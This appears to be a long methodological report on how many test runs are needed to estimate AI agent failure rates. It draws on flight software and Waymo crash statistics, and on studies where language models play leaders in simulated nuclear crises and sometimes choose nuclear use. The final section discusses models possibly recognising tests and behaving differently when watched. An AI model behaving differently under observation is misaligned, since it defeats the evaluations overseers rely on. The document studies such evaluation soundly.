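Suppose first that testers want to know a rate $p$ to within a margin $h$. The outcome of one run has variance $p(1-p)$, so the share of failures in $n$ independent runs has standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. Setting $h$ equal to that distance and solving for $n$ gives

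$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}.$$

For a rate near 35% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this comes to about 90 runs.

Now suppose they want to tell whether the share differs from a fixed value $p_0$, such as the 0.50 of a fair coin. They will announce a difference if the observed share lies more than 1.96 standard errors from $p_0$, which limits false alarms to 5%. If the true share is $p_1$, they also want a good chance of making the announcement. For a chance of 80%, known as 80% power, $p_1$ must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the cutoff. The distance between $p_0$ and $p_1$ has to cover both parts, and therefore

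$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

With $p_0=0.50$ and $p_1=0.35$, the numerator is about 1.38 and the denominator is 0.15 in absolute value, which gives 85 runs. With 20 runs, a standard test would detect this difference only about one time in four, so although the six similar variants all looked like fair coins, this is weak evidence that they are.

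Comparing two configurations is harder, because both rates are uncertain. The variances of the two estimates add, and the number of runs for each configuration is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

| Question | Independent runs |
|---|---|
| Estimate a 35% rate to within 10 points | 90 |
| Estimate a 35% rate to within 5 points | 350 |
| Estimate a 1% rate to within half a point | 1,500 |
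| Tell 35% from a fixed value of 50% | 85 |
| Tell 35% from 50% when both are estimates | 170 of each |
| Tell 1% from 2% when both are estimates | 2,300 of each |

The last row matters most for safety. A prompt change that doubles a 1% failure rate would be serious, but a team that made 200 runs before and after the change would most likely miss it. All these formulas rely on the normal approximation, which is poor when testers expect fewer than about five failures. A failure that has never occurred needs a different calculation.

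Some researchers now decide in advance how many runs or configurations to use. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times with different seeds and compared the results with 30 separate 30-day periods from a real forum. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) used a power calculation to choose 16 configurations. That was enough because the weakest expected effect was large, about 0.9 standard deviations of the difference between matched configurations.

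### What repetition cannot detect

More runs of one configuration give a better estimate of its failure rate, but they don't show whether a trivial change to the configuration would produce a completely different rate.

The best-known example comes from Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each agent's persona described a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was written as a bulleted list than when it was written as a plain paragraph.

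*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' fuller audit, puts the gap at 75.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 62 to 88. Over 30 runs in each format, cooperation was 98.2% with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. A researcher who used only the paragraph could have made a thousand runs and become very sure of a figure near 98%. The two versions also differ slightly in wording, so the layout may not be the whole cause, but hardly anyone would have expected the change in wording to matter either.

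The effect depends heavily on the model. The same format change made a difference of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Interaction between agents can also enlarge the effect. The format shifted a GPT-5.2 agent's cooperation by an average of 27 points when it played against simple fixed strategies, and by 75 when two such agents played each other. This makes sense if each agent responds to the other's defections, but DeepSeek's agents were slightly less sensitive to the format when they played each other.

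The two audits partly disagree about another simulation, in which 100 agents with fixed opinions interact on a social network. In the first, giving GPT-5.2 agents a longer feed of posts significantly strengthened the clustering of like-minded agents, while changing how often agents were active had no significant effect. In the second, activity had a significant effect and feed length did not. The second audit compared runs in pairs with matching seeds, which can reveal smaller effects, but that wouldn't explain why the effect of feed length disappeared. Apparently, the results of a robustness audit can depend on details of the configuration.

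Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran games with 12 open-weight models 9,115 times, changing one feature at a time. Changes that only presented the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content or design, such as a different persona or a shorter memory, did so in 56 of 111. A few of the presentation changes had large effects. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points.

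The count of 8 is probably too low, because each variant had only ten runs and each baseline 30. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50%, samples of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 50 percentage points, even before the correction for multiple tests.

Bin Tareaf found that populations of Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on a name in the baseline runs of a naming game with ten names, but always did when given a self-interested persona. If testers had been worried about agreement, say because the agents were sellers who might converge on a price, the baseline would have looked safe.

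### Dividing a budget between runs and configurations

The previous section's formula for dividing runs among tasks also applies to configurations. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance between runs of one configuration and $\tau^2$ the variance between the average results of different configurations. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) splits variance the same way to separate real differences between automatically improved agents from noise in their scores.

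If new configurations cost nothing to set up, the best estimate of the overall average comes from running each one once. Usually they do cost something, because someone has to write the variant and check that it works. If setting up a configuration costs as much as $c$ runs, the best number of runs for each is

$$n=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}}.$$

*Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, ran each model ten times. About 63% of the variance in scores was between models and 37% between runs of the same model, so $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is about 0.6. With that ratio, running a single favourite configuration ten times would be a poor use of the money. It would be best to run each configuration two or three times if a new one cost as much as ten runs, and about eight times if it cost as much as a hundred.

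That calculation applies to an average, but testers who worry about failures often want to find the bad configurations. Suppose the purchasing team's testers can make 600 runs, and that one in 20 reasonable prompt wordings fails in half of its runs while the others never fail. If they put all 600 runs into one wording, they will miss the problem 95% of the time. If they make ten runs of each of 60 wordings, they will find it about 95% of the time. Running 600 wordings once each would almost certainly produce some failures, but the testers couldn't tell whether particular wordings caused them or whether every wording fails occasionally. With ten runs per wording, five failures in one wording and none in the others would show that the wording was the cause.

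When testers compare many variants with one baseline, the baseline should get extra runs because every comparison uses it. With $K$ variants, the comparisons are most precise when the baseline gets $\sqrt{K}$ times as many runs as each variant. For nine variants, that is three times as many, the ratio Bin Tareaf used.

Testers can also change several features at once. Downes and colleagues varied one at a time, so each comparison was between two sets of 20 runs. If they had instead set every feature at random in each of their 160 runs, each comparison would have been between two sets of about 80. This would also have exposed features that matter only in combination. However, a dominant feature can hide the effects of the others. Half of the runs would have addressed the model as a player, and if those had all settled on M regardless of the other features, they would have provided no information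 about those features.

No budget is large enough to test every feature, so Ye and colleagues suggest starting with those most closely related to the claim, trying several options for each, and using more than one model before claiming anything about agents in general. For the purchasing team, this would mean varying how the catalogue displays delivery dates and how the buyer's instructions describe the deadline before varying the agents' names.

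A sensible plan is to spend perhaps half of the budget on a broad search and the rest on rerunning the configurations that looked worst. The failure-rate estimate has to come only from the reruns, because the worst result in a search is partly bad luck. If 30 wordings all had a true failure rate of 10%, and each had ten runs, at least one would show three or more failures about nine times in ten. Testers who reported that wording's observed rate would overstate its true rate at least threefold.

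## What failure-free driving and flying can show

The sample-size formulas in the previous section don't work when testers have seen no failures. The estimate $k/n$ and its standard error are then both zero, so ten clean runs would seem to prove that the system never fails. Engineers who certify flight software faced this problem long before anyone simulated teams of language models, and developers of self-driving cars faced it again, because both have to show that failures almost never happen.

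### The rule of three

If a run fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean series becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p\approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

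| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Chance that a system failing once in 1,000 runs passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

Suppose the purchasing team pays for late chairs in one run out of 1,000. About 90% of the time, a hundred test runs will show no failures. If the company then uses the team for 10,000 orders, it should expect ten failures, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. To show with 95% confidence that 10,000 orders would bring at most one failure on average, the testers need 30,000 runs without a failure, three times the number of orders in the deployment.

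### Flight software

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system required to have a failure probability of at most $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of $10^{10}$ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. By the rule of three, a failure-free test would have to run three times as long to bring the 95% upper bound on the failure rate down to the requirement.

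The requirement is so strict because aircraft fly so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure in 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, and each one adds to that chance.

Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement may not shorten testing much, because testing tends to find the frequent faults early and the rarer ones take longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.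 Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from one experimental program and found that the last fault that had to be fixed to meet the flight requirement would take 340,000 years to appear.

Another shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails $10^{-5}$ times per hour and the failures are independent, the system should fail only about $3\times10^{-10}$ times per hour. But if two versions actually fail together $10^{-7}$ times per hour because their programmers made similar mistakes, the system would fail some 300 times more often than calculated, and a 100-year test would still show no failures about nine times in ten. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence predicted. The same worry applies to the purchasing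 team if its analyst is supposed to catch the scout's errors and both run on the same model.

Butler and Finelli are slightly optimistic when they write that a year without a joint failure would make one confident that the rate is below $1.14\times10^{-4}$ per hour. That rate is one failure per year, and a system with that rate would have a 37% chance of getting through a year without a failure. The 95% upper bound is three times as high.

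Their calculation is more encouraging for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a controller that receives ten inputs per second needs 1.14 million years of testing for its first expected failure, while a system that receives one input a month needs 16 days. Flight controllers act too often to benefit, but the purchasing team might place one order a day while its testers simulate hundreds at once. With a lot of testing, they could show that it fails less than once in 10,000 orders, but not that it fails less than once in a billion.

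### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, asked how many miles autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by the 2013 rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

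| Miles needed to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes 80% power. The required distance grows rapidly as the difference from the human fatality rate shrinks, reaching 215 billion miles for a rate 5% lower. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't demonstrate safety by test driving alone and would also need other methods, such as virtual testing (which now includes adversarial search in simulated traffic).

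In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) replied that testers should count crashes instead of deaths. Driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths, and about a million miles would be enough. This is a good suggestion where the link between the common event and the rare one is stable. The purchasing team's testers could count orders placed without a confirmed delivery date, which are much more common than late chairs, but they would need some evidence that the same share of these orders goes wrong in each configuration.

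One fleet has since driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's lowest figure for deaths. It belongs to Waymo, the only American operator that publishes detailed driverless mileage. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), Waymo reported 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, 50 million of them in the final three months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 350 million by early December.

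However, the record includes a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. Counting one death raises the upper bound from $3.0/n$ to $4.7/n$, and the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

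### Common crashes and rare ones

There is now strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars have fewer common crashes than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly. Waymo also had fewer insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers over 25.3 million miles.

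Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, made their own comparison in the preprint *Rise of the machines*. They read the reports of hundreds of incidents and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Their figures cover about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, and the uncertainty in them grows quickly as crashes become rarer.

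| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | not given |

The cyclist row is compatible with Waymo being either much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and none about a third of the time. By the rule of three, the upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate is 2.7 times the human rate.

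More miles have since narrowed some of these gaps. In its own analysis of 270 million miles, Waymo found 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. Clubic reports the second reduction as 55 fewer crashes, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If Waymo's human benchmark is right, this is convincing evidence about serious crashes as a group, but there are still too few miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

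Bishop's assumption about crashes and injuries didn't hold exactly. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 22% of Waymo's crashes caused a non-fatal injury, compared with 37% of human drivers' crashes, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars had nobody inside. Counting crashes therefore understated Waymo's advantage in injuries, but it could overstate another system's.

### How much the prior matters

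Testers need Bayes' theorem and a prior to calculate the probability that the failure rate lies below a given value, because a 95% upper bound does not provide that probability. The prior describes how plausible they found each failure rate before the test. After $n$ clean runs, they multiply the prior plausibility of each rate $p$ by $(1-p)^n$ and rescale so that the total is 1.

If every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the rate is below $x$ after $n$ runs without a failure is $1-(1-x)^{n+1}$. This gives almost the same 95% upper bound as the rule of three. Other priors give very different probabilities that the purchasing team fails in fewer than one run in 1,000.

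| Belief before testing | Before | After 100 clean runs | After 3,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate equally plausible | 0.1% | 10% | 95% |
| Even odds: never fails, or fails in 1 run in 500 | 50% | 55% | 99.8% |
| Even odds: never fails, or fails in 1 run in 100 | 50% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Even odds: never fails, or any rate equally plausible | 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |

After 100 clean runs, the answer ranges from 10% to 99%, depending on what the testers believed at the start. The last three priors all start at 50% confidence. They differ in how often a faulty team would fail, which matters because 100 clean runs can rule out only a team that fails fairly often. After 3,000 clean runs, the prior matters much less.

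Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, if all failure rates per hour are equally plausible beforehand, a continuously operating system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure will survive another $t$ hours with probability $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion without failure.

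They also asked what someone would have to believe in order to give a system an even chance of lasting a million hours after a clean test of 1,000. They described prior beliefs by two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which act roughly like $a$ failures in $b$ hours of earlier experience. The chance of surviving another $t$ hours is then

$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a.$$

With $a=0.11$ and $b=837.2$, this comes to 50% for a million hours. The same person's prior already gave a 46% chance before the test, so the test added four percentage points.

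### Whether earlier evidence can replace runs

Testers rarely start from ignorance. They may know the model, have tested similar teams and have reasons to trust the design. In principle, this knowledge should let them use fewer runs, and for moderate targets it can save a lot of work.

Suppose that ten earlier purchasing teams, built in the same way, all met a target of failing in no more than one run in 1,000. If the testers began with no view about how often such teams meet the target, Littlewood and Strigini's formula $(n+1)/(n+2)$, with $n = 10$, gives the eleventh team an 11/12 chance of meeting it too. Suppose also that a team that meets the target fails in one run in 1,000, and one that misses it fails in one run in 100. About 60 clean runs then raise the probability that the new team meets the target to 95%. It would take about 330 clean runs if the testers started from even odds.

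The saving depends on both assumptions. If a team that misses the target fails in one run in 500, the testers need about 550 clean runs instead of 60. The 11/12 only makes sense if the new team resembles the old ones in whatever determines its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini observed that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity between software products. Language models make similarity harder to judge, since just turning a paragraph into a bulleted list changed cooperation between two agents by about 75 points in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

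Expert judgement has a similar weakness, because the expert may be wrong. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) treats an expert's confidence as part of the claim. An expert might be 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 runs, and have no idea what happens in the other 1% of cases. The chance of failure on the next run could then be as high as about 1%, nearly all of it from the expert's doubt. After 1,000 clean runs, that doubt shrinks so much that the worst case is about 1.4 in 100,000, whereas without the expert the estimate would be about one in 1,000. This improvement depends on the 99% being justified, which can't be checked with the 1,000 runs.

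For flight software, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining a good development record, proofs and long tests would help only slightly, because nothing available could justify a strong enough prior. They proposed designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such software. British nuclear industry guidelines at the time barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, and plants also used separate safety mechanisms. A company could similarly limit its reliance on the purchasing team by capping advance payments or having a person approve large ones.

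### When a clean record is good evidence

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. If the testers make 3,000 runs in batches of ten, and all ten runs in a batch always succeed or fail together, they have only 300 independent runs and an upper bound of 1% instead of 0.1%.

The runs also have to resemble actual use. Suppose 2% of real orders involve a kind of supplier that the simulation doesn't contain. Even after 3,000 clean runs, the overall failure rate could be as high as 2.1%, because the team might fail on every one of those orders. Waymo's record on city streets is similarly weak evidence about motorways. In May 2026 it paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Even on city streets, results vary widely. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San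 Francisco.

The upper bound of $3/n$ also assumes that the judge notices every failure. If the judge misses half of them, a run ends in a visible failure with probability $p/2$, and the bound doubles to $6/n$. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, no number of clean runs provides any evidence about that kind. Teoh and colleagues had the opposite problem. During the years they studied, Waymo had to report even trivial bumps to the federal regulator, while human drivers leave over half of their crashes unreported. Counting every report would have made Waymo look far worse than it is.

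Finally, the system has to stay the same. When testers find a failure and fix it, the earlier clean runs belong to a different configuration. Most fixes presumably help, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad one can do, and that the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be another long period without failures. A team that edits a prompt after every failure and stops at the first series of 100 clean runs can also get that series by chance. If each edit left the failure rate at 1%, each new series of 100 runs would have a 37% chance of being clean, so after five edits the team would probably have its clean series without having improved anything.

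## Nuclear use in simulated international crises

Unlike estimates of driverless car crashes, estimates of how language models would behave in a nuclear crisis can't be checked against real events. The evidence has to come from simulations in which models play the leaders of opposing states. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models may still shape the advice those humans receive. Repeating the simulations takes a lot of computation, since one run requires roughly a hundred calls to a model, and the outcome of most concern may appear in only a few runs.

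### Eight countries over fourteen days

Later work has borrowed heavily from the design in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Eight agents, all running on the same model, each lead a fictional country with its own goals and history. A run lasts 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each agent writes its private reasoning, sends messages and picks up to three actions from a list that ranges from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. Another model then summarises the consequences for everyone. Each run starts with an invasion, a cyberattack or, in the neutral scenario, no opening event. The study tested five models in all three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination, for a total of 150 runs.

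Each action earns points for severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear use. The escalation score for a turn is the average of the eight agents' totals.

Runs of the same configuration differed a lot. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score in some runs jumped by more than 50% in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted the jumps. They suggested pausing a run just before an escalation and rerunning it many times from there to see whether the model escalates every time.

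In ten neutral runs each, GPT-3.5 took 12 nuclear actions and Llama-2-Chat took four. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none in any scenario. These are counts of actions, not failure rates. Llama-2-Chat's four could have come from one to four runs, so between 10% and 40% of its runs included nuclear use.

### How an average hides the tail

Llama-2-Chat also had the lowest average escalation score of these four models in the neutral scenario. Someone who ranked the models by that score would have picked it as the safest.

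| Neutral scenario, average per run | GPT-4 | Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent escalations | 36.5 | 7.0 |
| Violent escalations | 0 | 6.0 |
| Nuclear actions | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average escalation score | 9.78 | 4.44 |

This is because the score averages over eight agents and 14 turns, or 112 agent-turns, so one nuclear action raises a run's average by only 60/112, or about 0.5 points. Llama's 0.4 nuclear actions per run therefore added about 0.2 points to its score, while GPT-4's non-violent escalations added 3.9 points to its score.

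Giving nuclear use a heavier weight wouldn't help much. Llama's average would exceed GPT-4's only if a nuclear action scored about 1,550 points instead of 60, and a handful of actions would then change the average a lot. Reporting the share of runs with at least one nuclear action next to the average is simpler.

### A replication with one small model

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, to test whether simple changes that any user could make would reduce escalation. It ran each version ten times.

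| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original prompt | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Prompt adds a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Agent first plans how to balance its goals against the risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Agent first considers how to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

The researchers conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They also call Mistral-7B a hard test, because they expected it to escalate faster than the models in the original study. But its baseline score was 6.37, well below GPT-4's 9.78 and GPT-3.5's 20.87.

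The evidence on nuclear use is much weaker than the evidence on averages. The baseline averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per agent per run, or about six across all ten runs, while the runs with the de-escalation prompt had none. If the six came from two runs, the baseline rate was about 20% of runs, and a prompt with no effect would still produce ten runs without nuclear use about 11% of the time. By the previous section's calculation for runs without failures, the rate with the de-escalation prompt could be as high as 26%.

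### Twenty-one matches between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assess the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announce an intention and then choose an action, which need not match the announcement. They choose simultaneously from a ladder of 30 actions. Each action has a number, not shown to the models, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for strategic nuclear war, an attack on the opponent's capital and population centres.

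Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 matches and 329 turns. Nine matches had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
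| Strategic threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic war (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The row for tactical use counts every action at 450 or above, including the threats at 850 and 950, so it somewhat overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. No model made a concession, and the mildest action any of them chose was a return to pre-crisis positions.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in matches with a deadline, where its median highest level was 900, compared with 175 in open-ended matches. It never went above 450 in an open-ended match, so a tester who repeated only those might have missed this behavior even after hundreds of runs. The deadline may not be the whole cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, the leader was warned of regime destruction and told to consider all options.

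Averages are misleading here too. Gemini was the only model that chose strategic nuclear war, even though it had the lowest average action level in matches with deadlines (180, compared with 198 for Claude and 200 for GPT-5.2).

### What GPT-5.2 chose and what the simulation produced

GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice without choosing it. The simulation has an accident rule, meant to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure. Whenever a model chooses an action at 125 or above, there is a 5%, 10% or 15% chance, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, that the software replaces it with an action one to three steps higher. The software tells only the model whose action was replaced that the change was an accident. In one match GPT-5.2 chose 950, a final nuclear warning, and in another it chose 725, a campaign of tactical strikes. The rule raised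 both to 1000, strategic nuclear war.

Payne gives the rate as 14%, or 2 of 14, because the match that GPT-5.2 played against itself counts twice. GPT-5.2 played 13 separate matches, so the rate per match is 2 of 13, or 15%. With so few matches, the 95% interval is best computed directly from the binomial distribution, which gives about 2% to 45%. The lower end is the rate at which two or more such matches in 13 would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which two or fewer would be equally unlikely.

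Even that wide interval understates the uncertainty, because it treats the 13 matches as draws from one configuration. The matches covered different opponents and scenarios, and both wars happened in deadline matches against Gemini. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose war in the 13 matches, but that result is compatible with a rate of up to 21%. GPT-5.2 may well be reluctant to take the last step, as Payne argues, but 13 matches are weak evidence for it.

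The accident rule makes it possible to calculate how choices turn into outcomes. Let $c_x$ be the probability that a model chooses level $x$ on a given turn, and $a$ the probability of an accident. The top four steps of the ladder are 725, 850, 950 and 1000. If accidents of one, two and three steps are equally likely, which Payne doesn't specify, the probability that the turn ends in strategic war is

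$$c_{1000}+a\left(c_{950}+\tfrac{2}{3}c_{850}+\tfrac{1}{3}c_{725}\right).$$

The term $c_{1000}$ reflects the agent's own choice. The rest comes from the disturbance, but it also depends on the agent, because an accident can start a strategic war only if the agent has already escalated close to the highest level.

Claude never chose strategic war, but luck may be a good part of the reason none of its moves led to one. Payne counts ten instances in which Claude reached exactly 850. If it chose that level each time and the accident rate was 10%, there was about a 50% chance that at least one accident would have led to strategic war.

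Testers can use the same reasoning to get more out of a few runs. They can count how often a model chooses 725, 850 or 950 and calculate the risk from that, instead of waiting for an accident to happen at the worst moment. They need to log the chosen action separately from the executed one, because the two are easy to confuse. Several footnotes in Payne's own paper describe level 1000 as GPT-5.2's choice when it was the executed action.

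None of this gives a rate for the real world, because the accident rates of 5% to 15% were made up for the simulation. If real accidents of this kind affected one decision in 1,000, a choice of 950 would lead to strategic war one time in 1,000 instead of one in ten. Setting $a$ to zero in the formula doesn't give the rate for nominal runs either, because accidents happened in 86% of matches and affected what came later. Some models reasoned that an accident had made them look unpredictable and tried to exploit that impression. To learn what the models do without accidents, someone would have to rerun the matches with the rule switched off.

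### The same question asked five times

Jensen and colleagues could repeat their tests far more because their benchmark does not involve agents interacting. It consists of multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a state and picks one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. They varied the state and added sentences to the text to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

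Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The share of prompts that can draw both kinds of answer must be higher, because a model that picks a nuclear option 5% of the time will give non-nuclear answers in all five runs 77% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from the order of the options rather than sampling.

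Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation. It chose no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of responses, but it also chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9%.

Changing which state the models advised had a larger effect than adding alarming sentences. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of responses when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though some of the differences between states may reflect real military doctrine. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, with no significant effect on the other five models. These shifts are small compared with the 75-point change in cooperation from persona layout, described in an earlier section, but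 they are large for a study measuring a rate of 1% or 2%.

### Whether the models think it is a game

One objection to all these results is that the models may recognise the scenarios as tests. A model that does so might behave unusually well because someone is watching, or unusually badly because nobody can get hurt.

Some evidence suggests that framing a decision as a game affects what models choose. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) presents a nuclear launch as a move in a board game because several models refuse to answer when asked directly. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of the 30 runs for each combination of scenario and language, whereas it never chose strategic war in Payne's matches. But the two set-ups differ in much more than the framing. In Touchent's game, the opponent has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate, and a launch wins at once.

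Touchent's rates are also sensitive to language. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to launch, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the 40% rate to 93%.

Rivera and colleagues tested the objection more directly. In their standard prompt, they told the agents that their actions would have real-world consequences. In another version, they told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 that everything was a simulation with no effect on human lives. Average escalation did not change significantly for any of the three, and GPT-3.5 may have taken fewer violent and nuclear actions when told it was a simulation. With ten runs of each version, the experiment could detect only a large effect, and newer models may respond differently.

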